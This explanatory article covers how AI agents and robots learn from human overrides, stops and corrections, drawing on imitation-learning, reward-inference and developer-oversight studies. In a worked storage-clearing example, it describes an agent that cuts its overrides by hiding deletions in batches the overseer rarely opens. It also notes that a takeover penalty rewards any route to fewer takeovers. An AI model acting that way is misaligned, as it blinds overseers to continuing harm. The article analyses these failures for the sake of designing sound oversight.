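# Learning from Human Overrides of AI Systems Without Giving the AI Control of Its Own Oversight

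## What a human override is, and what makes up oversight

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions to complete a task, such as a warehouse robot that picks parts or a language model that edits code and runs commands on a company's computers. Agents make mistakes, so the people who use them usually keep some way to intervene. They can press a stop button, take over the controls, or undo what the agent has just done. An intervention of this kind is an override, and the person with authority to carry one out is the overseer.

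An override immediately limits the damage an agent can do. It also shows that somebody found the agent's choice wrong, or at least unwelcome, which engineers can use to improve the agent. But the agent can also learn from an override that overseers are an obstacle, so learning from overrides is as much an AI safety problem as an engineering one.

Take a company whose storage fills up with old files. It gives an agent the job of clearing them. The agent does 1,000 jobs a month, each one a folder to deal with, and in 200 of them it would do harm if left alone, by deleting something that somebody still needs. An overseer can stop it. (One bad job in five is a poor rate for a real product, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.)

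### Overrides and their near relatives

An override occurs when a person stops, replaces or reverses an action the agent has chosen. If the person had done nothing, the action would have gone ahead or its effects would have stood. Refusing an agent's request for permission is therefore not an override, because the agent also would not have acted if the person had not answered.

| Event | In the storage example | Does it carry a correction? |
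|---|---|---|
| Override by stopping | The overseer halts a deletion | No, only that this action was unwelcome |
| Override by replacing | The overseer halts it and archives the folder | Yes |
| Override by reversing | The overseer restores the folder from a backup | In part: the earlier state was better |
| Refused request for approval | The agent asks before deleting, and the answer is no | Only if a reason or an alternative comes with it |
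| Edit to finished work | The overseer fixes errors in the agent's monthly report | Yes |
| New instruction | "Skip the legal department from now on" | Sometimes, though often of the request and not of the agent |
| Preference rating | The overseer picks the better of two clearance plans | No, only a comparison |
| Permanent shutdown | The company retires the agent | No |

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change $\Delta\xi$ that a person makes to a stretch of imperfect behaviour $\xi$, such that $\xi + \Delta\xi$ is better than $\xi$. A bare stop is not a correction in this sense, because it does not show what the agent should have done. A demonstration is not one either, because the person shows good behaviour from scratch, whatever the agent did. A learning method can also ignore part of a correction. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous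 Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey of robot learning, describes a method that takes full corrections from people but uses only the fact that they intervened.

European law lists some of these powers separately. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the AI Act requires that the overseer of a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and also to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt. Both count as overrides in the sense used here. (This requirement does not apply yet. According to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, the rules for the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027.) *Structured Authority Injection* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "override" differently, for a standing order that an operator places at the top of everything a planning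 agent reads. By the definition above, that is a new instruction.

Refused approval requests are the easiest to confuse with overrides, and coding agents produce many requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, refuse 3% of its requests to run an action but 39% of the plans it proposes. Since August 2026, new sessions on several subscriptions have started with an automated check in place of the requests to run an action. A command blocked by that check is not a human override because no person took part, though the two may look similar in a log.

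Overrides are harder to separate from edits, and no definition will make the line sharp. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Baumann and colleagues of 6,000 coding sessions, in which only 44% of the code that agents wrote remained in the final commits, the saved versions of the project. Presumably much of the rest was lost to ordinary rewriting, but a developer who throws out an agent's entire change has effectively reversed its action.

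People can give an agent new instructions in the middle of a task without objecting to anything it has done. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested web-browsing agents whose users added to, revised or retracted part of a request mid-task. These interruptions did not reset the agent or cancel its progress, and the revisions corrected the user's own mistakes. At the other extreme, a permanent shutdown leaves no agent in service to improve, though its developers may learn something for the next one.

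### How developers oversee software agents

Programmers were early to hand real work to agents. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. They found four kinds of oversight work: setting limits before the agent starts, planning the task with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result. The developers rarely watched the agent run, and most never made a point of looking at its reasoning while it worked. They talked most about review. The researchers suspect this is because the developers split the work into small pieces that were each finished quickly, so a glance at the end seemed enough.

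These developers sometimes intervened bluntly. One had found that redirecting an agent that had gone astray did not work, so the developer would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. This is an override followed by a new instruction, and a log that recorded only the stop would miss the correction, which is in the rewritten prompt. Another developer kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. The developer who restarted the agent could not choose its model because another team had set it up, and the person who sees a mistake is often not the person who can change the agent.

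Seventeen people doing small tasks in the summer of 2025 are a weak basis for general conclusions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents a year later, and 57% said that they watched the output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way (65%). Other reasons were that it had changed more than they had asked for (51%) or was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%). So the storage agent example, with its harmful deletions, illustrates the rarer and more serious kind of override.

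People who say they intervene when needed may still do so rarely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found in usage records that new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) and experienced users in about 9%. By the company's automated sorting, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, 7% because the user already had enough help, and 5% because the user wanted something different. An interruption therefore doesn't always indicate a mistake, which matters a good deal when using overrides as evidence.

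### From one override to a changed agent

Suppose the storage agent begins to delete a folder of contracts from 2019 that nobody has opened for four years. The overseer knows that the legal department must keep contracts for ten years, and overrides the agent by stopping the deletion.

The next step is to record what information the agent had, which action it chose, how far it got, who stopped it and sometimes why. Only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they log or audit what their agents do.

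A person or an algorithm must then turn the record into a lesson, a claim about how the agent should behave in future. "Keep this folder", "keep all contracts" and "keep whatever the legal department owns" all fit this one stop equally well. The lesson becomes a proposed change once it is put into a form that can affect the agent, such as a new line in its instructions or a batch of training examples. The last step is release, when someone tests the change, perhaps on last month's jobs, approves it and puts the altered agent to work. Until then, the company has saved only this folder, and the agent would still delete the next one like it.

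Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) found much the same path in *The Work Behind Delegation*, for which they observed 19 developers and had them draw their own workflows. When developers find a fault, they either instruct the agent again or repair the work by hand. They only sometimes go on to revise the lasting files that guide later jobs, a stage the researchers call "Update Assets".

A lesson can end up in any of four places:

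- The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour. Training on a few hundred recorded overrides may change how the agent treats folders that no overseer ever saw, for better or worse, and nobody can read the lesson off the weights afterwards or cleanly take it out.
- A learned reward function. Here engineers use the overrides to fit a separate rule that scores outcomes, and then train the agent to score well on it. Any error in the scoring passes into every agent that trains against it.
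- Memory or written rules, in plain language, which the agent reads before it starts. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed called such an instruction file "the most important asset". People can inspect a rule like this and delete it in a second. The agent can also fail to follow it.
- The agent's code and tools. The company could take away the delete command for contract folders, or add a program that checks each deletion against the legal department's list.

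Developers notice the difference between the last two. One developer quoted by Park and colleagues complained that an agent could read written guidance and then let it be "quietly deprioritised once context fills up". The developer said that a hook, a small program that runs automatically at a set point in the agent's work, instead "fires every time".

### The parts of the oversight arrangements

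None of those four places settles who gets to override the agent or what happens next. That depends on the oversight arrangements, which have parts of their own:

- who may override the agent, and how many of its jobs they have time to follow
- the means of doing it: a stop button, a way to take over, backups that make reversal possible
- which actions wait for approval and which go ahead by default
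- what the overseer sees, and how soon
- what goes into the record, and who can alter it
- who, or what, draws the lesson
- who tests, approves and releases the change, and who can withdraw it

Overseers need to be able to see what an AI system is doing, as well as stop it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied a web-browsing agent whose users could edit its plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. These powers were useful only once users had noticed an error. In a trial with 12 people, a redesigned display helped participants find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their overall accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display that the agent was right.

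The two lists overlap in places. For example, a deny list stores a lesson and also limits what the agent may do, so it is hard to say whether an agent that edits the list has improved itself or changed its own oversight.

### How an agent learns from reward

Much of the theory about overrides comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from scores. The state, $s$, is the situation the agent faces, here a folder with its age, owner and date of last use. The action, $a$, is what the agent does in that state, here deleting the folder, archiving it or leaving it alone. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. The reward, $r$, is the numerical score the agent receives after acting. For example, the storage company might give one point for each folder cleared.

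Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, a point that arrives $t$ steps from now is worth $\gamma^t$ points today, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a point ten steps away is worth about 0.35. The value of an action in a state, written $Q(s,a)$, is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards.

An agent does not start out knowing these values and has to estimate them from experience. In the method known as Q-learning, it takes an action, receives a reward $r$, arrives in a new state $s'$ and adjusts its estimate:

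$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

The bracket is the gap between the agent's previous estimate and the value implied by its latest experience, and $\alpha$ sets the fraction of that gap each update closes. Suppose the agent rates deleting the contracts folder at 2.0, with $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The overseer stops it, the agent receives no point, and the best action in the next state is worth 1.0. The new estimate is $2.0 + 0.1 \times (0.9 - 2.0) = 1.89$. The calculation doesn't include the reason the agent received no point. The agent is now slightly less inclined to delete such folders, although nobody has written down a lesson or approved a change.

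The same vocabulary applies to agents built on language models, although they mostly do not keep a running table of values like this. Reward shapes their weights during training, and after deployment they learn mainly from the text they read.

### Improvement and control

If overrides never change the storage agent, the overseer faces the same 200 harmful choices every month for as long as the company uses it. Overrides therefore have to change the agent for it to improve. That requirement is easy to meet on its own, and so is the requirement for control, which is that the agent not decide who may override it, what those people see, or what follows from an override.

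It is convenient to let the agent do more of the work. One developer in the online discussions that Park and colleagues collected keeps a file called MISTAKES.md, which the agent has standing orders to update whenever it gets something wrong. This saves effort and is probably harmless for coding mistakes, but it lets the agent judge what counts as a mistake and how to word the lesson. By contrast, Tran and colleagues' planning agent can read the operator's standing orders but cannot create, change or delete them. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for robots, in which a separate layer of software outside the agent determines whether and how each action goes ahead and gives people a way to override it.

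Suppose the storage agent makes 200 harmful choices a month and the overseer catches three in four, so there are 150 overrides and 50 harms. If a good lesson halves the agent's harmful choices to 100 and the overseer stays as alert as before, there are 75 overrides and 25 harms. If the agent instead learns nothing about files but starts doing more of its deleting in large batches that the overseer rarely opens, it still makes 200 harmful choices, and the overseer catches 75 and misses 125. Overrides fall from 150 to 75 a month in both cases, so nobody could tell from that count alone which had happened.

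## What a learner can infer from an override

Suppose the overseer stops the agent from deleting the contracts folder and archives the folder instead. The record of that event contains an example of what the agent should have done, the moment somebody decided that things were going wrong, and some evidence of what the company cares about. Researchers have built learning methods on each of these. The methods need different assumptions about the person and can produce quite different agents from the same record. How far to trust any of them depends on how strongly an override indicates that the agent made a mistake.

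### How strongly an override points to harm

The overseer in the last example caught three in four harmful jobs and never stopped a harmless one. Take a more alert but jumpier overseer, who stops 80% of the harmful jobs and also 5% of the harmless ones, because a folder can look important and turn out to be rubbish. In a month this overseer stops 160 of the 200 harmful jobs and 40 of the 800 harmless ones. Before anybody reacts, the chance that a given job is harmful is 0.2. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance after an override:

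$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{override}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.16}{0.20} = 0.8$$

When the overseer doesn't stop a job, that is also evidence about whether the job is harmful. The overseer lets 800 jobs through, of which 40 are harmful, so the chance that an allowed job is harmful is 40/800, or 0.05. The chance falls from 0.2 to 0.05 because this overseer would probably have stopped a harmful job. If nobody were watching, every job would go through and the chance would stay at 0.2.

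An override multiplies the odds of harm by 0.8/0.05, or 16, and silence multiplies them by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. The resulting probability therefore depends heavily on how likely harm was to begin with. If only one in 100 deletions of temporary files does harm, an override by the same overseer raises the chance of harm to about 0.14, so the overseer was still probably wrong. Silence is weaker evidence per job than an override, but there are four silent jobs for every override, so a learner that keeps only the overrides ignores most of the month's jobs.

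### Copying what the person did

The simplest way to use a takeover is to treat the person's action as the right answer and train the agent to produce it. This is a kind of imitation learning, in which a policy learns from examples of somebody doing the task. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, uses only recorded demonstrations, and its small errors compound. A car that drifts slightly off the demonstrated line reaches places that no demonstration covers, where it drifts further. Luo, Dong and colleagues explain in *RLIF* (2023) that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length, so a task twice as long can accumulate four times the error.

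*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, introduced a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, an expert supplies the right action for every state the learner reaches, and the learner retrains on everything collected so far. In the notation of *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018), round $t$ is

$$\pi_t = \beta(t)\,\pi^* + (1-\beta(t))\,\hat\pi_t, \qquad \hat\pi_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{s_i \in \mathcal{D}_t} \ell\big(\pi(s_i), \pi^*(s_i)\big)$$

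Here $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, $\hat\pi_t$ is the learner's current policy, and $\pi_t$ is the mixture of the two that chooses the actions, with the expert's share set by $\beta(t)$. The set $\mathcal{D}_t$ holds the states from every round so far, and the loss $\ell$ is large where the learner's choice differs from the expert's. Because the expert now corrects the learner's own mistakes, the error grows only in proportion to the task's length. The original tests included a kart-racing game with a human expert and Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert.

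DAgger doesn't need overrides, since the expert can label states without touching the controls. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argued in *HG-DAgger* that this can be unsafe, and that people label badly when the machine seems to respond to them late. Their version lets the person take over at will. The learner adds the pairs $(s_t, a_t)$ from the steps the person controlled to its data and retrains by the same rule. HG-DAgger beat DAgger and behavioural cloning at driving, in simulation and with a real car.

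For the storage agent, the override adds one training pair, which matches the state "contracts folder" with the action "archive". A stop with no replacement action adds no pair unless the engineers decide to count "do nothing" as the right answer.

A learner that copies the person also copies whatever the person does badly. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Braking hard is right at that moment, but a car that learns only to brake hard will keep getting into situations that require it.

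### Learning from when the person took over

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses both the timing of a takeover and the actions that follow it. It assumes that the expert considers some combinations of state and action good enough, lets the robot continue while it stays within them, and takes over to steer it back as soon as it leaves them. The learner can therefore infer that the robot's actions were bad just before a takeover and good enough during the rest of its time in control, even where the expert would have acted differently.

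The method learns a score $Q_\theta(s,a)$, where $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training adjusts. This $Q$ is a cost, so low is good, the reverse of the value $Q$ in the previous section. Each kind of evidence puts a constraint on it:

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q_\theta(s,a) &\le B && \text{if the expert left the robot alone}\\
Q_\theta(s,a) &> B && \text{if a takeover followed shortly}\\
Q_\theta(s,a) &< Q_\theta(s,a') && \text{if the expert, in control, chose } a \text{ and not } a'
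\end{aligned}
$$

The threshold $B$ is arbitrary, and Spencer and colleagues set it to 0. The penalty for breaking a constraint equals the size of the breach, and each round of training picks the $\theta$ with the lowest total penalty over all the data so far. If the storage agent scores deleting the contracts folder at −0.5 and a human stops it, the breach is 0.5 and training pushes the score up towards 0. If it scores deleting temporary files at 0.3 and nobody objects, the breach is 0.3 and training pushes the score down.

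Spencer and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, a learner can get close to the best policy available to it from yes-or-no feedback alone, such as presses of an emergency stop. They also proved that a learner that only copies what the human does during takeovers may be arbitrarily bad at preventing further ones, because nothing in its training favours avoiding the situations that lead to them.

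The next test of the method used a real one-tenth-scale car, which had to learn to make a sharp right turn without hitting anything. At each step the car chose among 64 short manoeuvres, using features such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Every method started from the same bad settings and one complete example, and trained for 24 rounds of up to 70 steps. The human expert had practised intervening consistently.

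| Method | Expert's steps before the car stopped crashing | All steps | Jerkiness of the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Over 1,680 (it never stopped) | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | | | 0.0114 |

Expert Intervention Learning, which also learns from the expert's silence, needed more expert control here than HG-DAgger (311 steps against 223) and twice as much driving overall, but it produced a smoother ride. HG-DAgger's car wove from side to side because most of its data came from the expert's jerky rescues, whereas the other car had also learned from the uneventful stretches in between. In simulation, with a program as the expert, Expert Intervention Learning also required less expert effort. The simulations also showed that an expert can intervene too much as well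 as too little, because constant intervention keeps the learner from reaching the states it most needs to learn about.

### Treating a takeover as a penalty

Luo and colleagues dropped the idea that the person's actions are worth copying. For many tasks it is easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well, so their method, RLIF, uses the takeover itself as a reward signal:

$$r(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the person takes over at step } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

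An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest total reward, which is the one with the fewest and latest takeovers. Nobody has to write a reward function for the task. The person's own steps also go into the data, though the agent is free to do better than the person did.

Once the car with the nervous safety driver is skidding, the driver will take over whatever the car does next, so the Q-learning rule from the previous section gives every action in that state a value of −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the action that started the skid is worth −0.9. Slowing down before the bend leads to no takeover and is worth 0, so the car learns to slow down. Earlier actions get no penalty if the car could still avoid a takeover after them, because the rule values a state by the best action available in it.

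All this needs the person to be likelier to step in when the agent is doing badly. In one of their simulations, Luo and colleagues modelled an overseer who intervenes with a probability of about 0.95 whenever the agent's action is worse than the expert's by more than a set margin. The overseer's judgement can be better than their skill: somebody may see that a grasp is going wrong without being able to do it properly themselves. On simulated control tasks, RLIF did on average two to three times as well as the best DAgger variant, and its lead was larger when the expert was poor. They also ran it on a real robot with a human operator. (A penalty on takeovers favours any way of having fewer of them, good driving being only one, and a later section deals with the others.)

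### Inferring what the person wants

A car that avoids takeovers need not have any notion of why the driver wanted the wheel. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat an intervention as evidence about the reward function in the person's head. They model it as a choice $c^*$ from a set $\mathcal{C}$ of things the person could have done. A grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into a trajectory, a whole course of robot behaviour that a reward function $r$ can score. People tend to pick the option with the higher score:

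$$P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c^*))\big)}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose the best option. They choose at random when $\beta = 0$ and almost always choose the best option when $\beta$ is very large.

With an off switch there are two options. If the person does nothing, the robot carries on along its planned trajectory $\xi_R$. If the person presses the switch, the result is $\xi_{\text{off}}$, which follows the plan up to that moment and then stands still. A press therefore amounts to a statement that $\xi_{\text{off}}$ is probably better than $\xi_R$, and Bayes' rule turns it into an update on every reward function the learner is considering:

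$$P(r \mid \text{off}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_{\text{off}}))}{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_{\text{off}})) + \exp(\beta\, r(\xi_R))}\; P(r)$$

Suppose the storage agent is considering two reward functions, "clear" and "keep". Deleting an old contracts folder scores +1 under "clear" and −1 under "keep", and stopping scores 0 under both. With $\beta = 2$, the overseer would stop the deletion with probability 0.12 if "clear" were right and 0.88 if "keep" were. A learner that starts out giving "keep" a 20% chance moves to 65% after one stop and 93% after another. The same formula applies when the overseer doesn't intervene, so letting the first deletion go would have lowered the probability of "keep" from 20% to 3%.

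A replacement gives the learner more information than a stop. If the overseer archives the folder, the learner can infer that they preferred archiving to every other option they had. But this requires the learner to know what those options were. Jeon and colleagues warn that an implicit set of options is risky because nobody observes it directly. If the overseer's screen has a stop button but no way to archive, a learner that assumes archiving was possible will take each bare stop as a sign that the overseer would rather not archive.

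The alert overseer's stop rates show another weakness of the formula, which treats every mistake as a sign that little was at stake. To fit a stop rate of 80% for harmful deletions, the learner must score those deletions $1.4/\beta$ below stopping, and to fit a stop rate of 5% for harmless ones, it must score them $2.9/\beta$ above stopping. It would then conclude that clearing out rubbish matters about twice as much to the company as keeping a folder somebody needs, when the overseer had simply missed one harmful job in five.

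### Rules and edits for language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can learn from corrections written in words, but those corrections are often incomplete. *LiveAsset* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 331 messages in which users of coding agents corrected or clarified something. In 135 of them, the user pointed out a problem without stating what they wanted.

LiveAsset therefore looks at three things together: the agent's result before the correction, the correction itself, and the revised result. From these a language model writes an "intent", which has an explanation of why the user cares, a list of requirements that a program can check, and any relevant facts. Each intent $j$ comes with two yes-or-no tests on a request $q$ and the agent's work $y$. The first, $\alpha_j(q,y)$, is 1 if the intent applies, and the second, $\beta_j(q,y)$, is 1 if the work satisfies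 it. A correction shows that at least one applicable intent went unmet, and the aim from then on is that none does:

$$\exists j:\ \alpha_j = 1 \,\wedge\, \beta_j = 0 \qquad\text{becomes}\qquad \alpha_j = 1 \Rightarrow \beta_j = 1 \ \text{ for all } j$$

When another correction arrives, the system revises or adds intents and keeps the earlier requirements that the new correction doesn't contradict.

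For the contracts folder, the explanation might combine the legal department's ten-year rule, the requirement that the agent not delete younger contracts, and the folder's date. That explanation would apply to the next contracts folder but not to the holiday photos, provided the overseer had mentioned the legal department at some point. LiveAsset also checks the agent's work against its intents and sends back whatever falls short. This check happens after the agent's tools have acted but before the user sees the reply, which is early enough to correct a draft product review but too late to prevent a deletion.

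Liu and colleagues tested this on five benchmarks. On one that covered web research and report writing, an agent running on GPT-6 Luna met 22% of users' requirements when it started afresh and 93% with LiveAsset. With the full transcript of the earlier corrections instead, it met 80%. On a set of changed tasks, the transcript did almost as well as LiveAsset (93% against 96%), and with another model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, it did better (96% against 87%). A large part of the gain therefore came from having the corrections to read. Removing the explanations lowered scores on the repeated tasks by between 3 and 14 percentage points, which gives some support for recording why a person objected. However, the users were simulated, and the simulator could see the benchmark's scoring criteria, whereas few real overseers know so exactly what they want.

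Edits to finished work can also change a model's weights. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, pointed out that one edit supports several of the readings above. Write $x$ for the request, $y$ for the agent's draft and $y'$ for the version the user leaves behind:

- As a label, the edit is text to imitate, and training maximises the average of $\log \pi(y' \mid x)$.
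- As a preference, it shows only that $y'$ is better than $y$. Training then raises the probability of $y'$ relative to $y$, compared with the original model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, by maximising the average of $\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \tfrac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)} - \beta \log \tfrac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\big)$, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
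- As a cost, it is the amount of text the user had to change. The cost is zero when the user changes nothing, so silence counts here as well.

One experiment compared imitation with preference learning on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, using 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails. Another language model played the users. "Strong" users fixed everything they disliked in a draft, and "weak" users fixed only some of it. Each model's score was the amount of editing its next 200 drafts needed. For summaries, the model scored about 0.95 before this training. Imitating strong users cut that to 0.54, but imitating weak users barely helped (0.93). Preference learning lowered the score to 0.83 with weak users' edits but raised it to 1.08 with strong users' edits. Training on both objectives at once gave 0.21 and 0.36.

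The weak result for imitation matches the paper's theory. If people repair only part of a draft, copying the repaired version leaves a gap that more data can't close, because the agent is imitating a half-finished text. The combination did not always do best, though, and preference learning alone beat it on emails edited by weak users (0.34 against 0.49). An engineer deciding which reading of an override to use first needs to know whether the overseers correct drafts fully or only in part.

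### Robots that learned from takeovers in 2026

The results with physical robots involve real people and small numbers of trials. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, gave the operator a headset that draws the robot's planned path in the room, so that the person can take over before the mistake happens. While the person steers, the system keeps computing what the policy would have done. Each such moment yields a rejected plan $A^-$ and the corrected motion $A^+$ from the same starting point, and training minimises

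$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\ell_\theta(A^-) - \ell_\theta(A^+)\,]\big)$$

where $\ell_\theta$ measures how badly the policy fits a given motion. The loss falls as the policy comes to fit the person's correction better than its own plan. For each condition they collected five correction episodes, each of which could include several takeovers, and retrained the policy afterwards.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that keeps learning while the operator works. The large model stays frozen, and a small network learns to add a correction to each of its actions. During a takeover, the network's target is roughly the difference between where the person moved the robot and where the large model would have moved it. When nobody takes over, the target is the network's own current output, with a lower weight, so the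 lack of an override counts as a weaker signal to keep making the same corrections. The task was to push three kinds of plug into a power strip.

| Study and task | Human correction | Success before | After copying the takeovers (HG-DAgger) | After the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues: put a pot on a stove, a carrot in it and the lid on | 5 episodes | 4% | 24% | 52% |
| Jiang and colleagues: fold a towel | 5 episodes | 32% | 32% | 64% |
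| Jiang and colleagues: put a lemon in a drawer and close it | 5 episodes | 0% | 68% | 92% |
| Guo and colleagues: insert a plug | 2 hours | 10% | 20% | 53% |

(The carrot figures are for a policy trained from scratch on ten demonstrations, and the towel and lemon figures for a pretrained model with ten demonstrations of each task.)

Those are large gains from very little correction. Still, each of Jiang and colleagues' figures comes from 25 trials, and the plug figures come from 30, in which successes rose from 3 to 16. The comparison with copying also changes both the method and the training data, since the copying method learned from takeovers made without the headset. When Jiang and colleagues gave both methods the same headset data, the new one still did clearly better on the towel and carrot tasks, slightly better on the lemon task, and no better on a banana-picking task. It was also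 fragile, never completing the carrot task when trained on a mixture of early and late takeovers. Plain copying did better with the mixture than with either kind alone.

The timing of takeovers also affected how the robots moved. Policies that learned from late takeovers often performed recovery motions when nothing had gone wrong, about ten times as often as policies that learned from early ones. The model car that weaved was also making recovery motions it didn't need.

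Guo and colleagues also tried a language model, GPT-6 Astra, whose weights they could not change. Their program described each takeover in the model's next prompt, giving the robot's state when the person took over and when they handed back control. In simulation, the model's success rate at attaching a camera to a tripod rose from 0% to 50%. They report that two or three takeovers at the same kind of failure often made that failure rare.

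### Who was in control at each step

A learner can also draw the wrong lesson from a takeover. Suppose a robot grasps a cup badly, a person takes over and saves it, and the cup ends up on the shelf. If the system scores the run as a success and credits every step, the bad grasp gets credit too. This is an example of what engineers call credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions deserve credit or blame for an outcome.

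In a made-up example, a robot picking up cups succeeds 10% of the time with a hasty grasp and 85% with a careful one, and a person standing by rescues nine failures in ten. If the records count rescues as successes, the hasty grasp succeeds 91% of the time and the careful one 98.5%, so the gap shrinks from 75 points to 7.5. If the careful grasp also takes ten steps longer and the discount factor is 0.99, its value falls to 0.89, below the hasty grasp's 0.91, and the learner prefers the hasty one. That estimate is accurate while the person stays, but once the person leaves, the robot drops nine cups in ten.

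In *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robots that improve from their own experience, Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) warn of the same problem more generally: training can reinforce an error in judging an outcome, and the robot then acts on that error with real hardware. Software agents can have this problem too. If the overseer restores a deleted folder from backup and the system closes the job as "completed", the deletion is recorded as a success.

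The remedy is to record who was in control at every step. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training in Deployment*, built a system for two-armed robots around such a record. It divides each run into stretches of 50 actions and labels each stretch $A$ by its source:

$$\ell(A) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{a person controlled all of it}\\ 1 & \text{the policy controlled all of it}\\ \varnothing & \text{control changed hands, so training leaves it out}\end{cases}$$

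The policy receives the label as an extra input during training and learns to produce both kinds of motion. When the robot works alone, the label is fixed at 0 so that the policy produces the kind of motion a person would. The policy can thus learn about the task from the robot's own successful stretches without treating them as expert demonstrations.

One of the four tasks was to fit a screwdriver bit into a holder. The system kept 41 successful runs from the training session, in which a person was in control for 3.7% of the time, or about 48 seconds. In 20 trials without help, the robot then completed an average of 80% of the task's stages. It averaged 65% when trained without the labels and 67.5% when trained on only the human-controlled stretches. These differences are only suggestive because they come from a single task. Both this system and one that collected the same amount of data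 but trained afterwards improved on the starting policy in all four tasks, and they ended with about the same performance, so learning during the session mainly made the improvement available sooner.

Gu and colleagues point out that a record of who was in control does not show whether an action was good. Their system keeps only successful runs, including rescued ones, so a bad grasp just before a rescue can stay in the data as ordinary robot behaviour. Assigning blame also requires choosing how far back from the takeover to look. RLIF penalises only the step before the takeover and relies on the learning rule to pass the penalty back to earlier steps. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15 steps as bad, about three metres of driving, because their controller planned 15 steps ahead. Neither choice would suit the storage agent, because an overseer who restores a folder on Friday may be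 reversing a deletion the agent made on Monday, 100 harmless jobs earlier.

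## How reliable overrides are, and what they have improved

The learning methods described so far all assume that an overseer who steps in usually makes things better. Several of their designers tested them with a program in place of a human overseer, so those tests didn't include people getting bored, fumbling the controls or changing their minds about how to pick up a cup.

### How good people's corrections are

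In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight participants, all familiar with operating robots remotely, watched a simulated robot arm learn three tasks and took over with a hand controller when it was failing or making no progress. Their 24 sessions produced about 200,000 steps, of which the participants controlled about 40,000.

To grade the corrections, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its value function $Q^*$ to compare the person's action with the robot's. The person's action had the higher value in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. At the lower end of that range, the robot's action was at least as good in nearly half the cases.

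The robot received a reward only on reaching the goal, so an action's value shrinks with every step still to go. The researchers could therefore turn values into distances:

$$\text{Subopt}(s,a) = \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s,a^*)}$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of steps to the goal after action $a$, and $a^*$ is the best action available. A score of 1 is perfect. Ordinary human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections averaged 3.16, so people did worse when correcting the robot than when doing the task from the start. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from the goal than when the person took over.

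These figures probably make people look somewhat worse than they were. The examiner is a learned estimate, and it gives lower scores to people whose plans differ from the reference policy's. For example, someone who grasps an object from the left loses points halfway through if the reference policy grasps from the right. The controller also allowed only simple movements. And the figures measure what people did once they had control, not whether they were right to take it. An overseer can be right to stop the deletion of the contracts folder and still archive it in the wrong place afterward.

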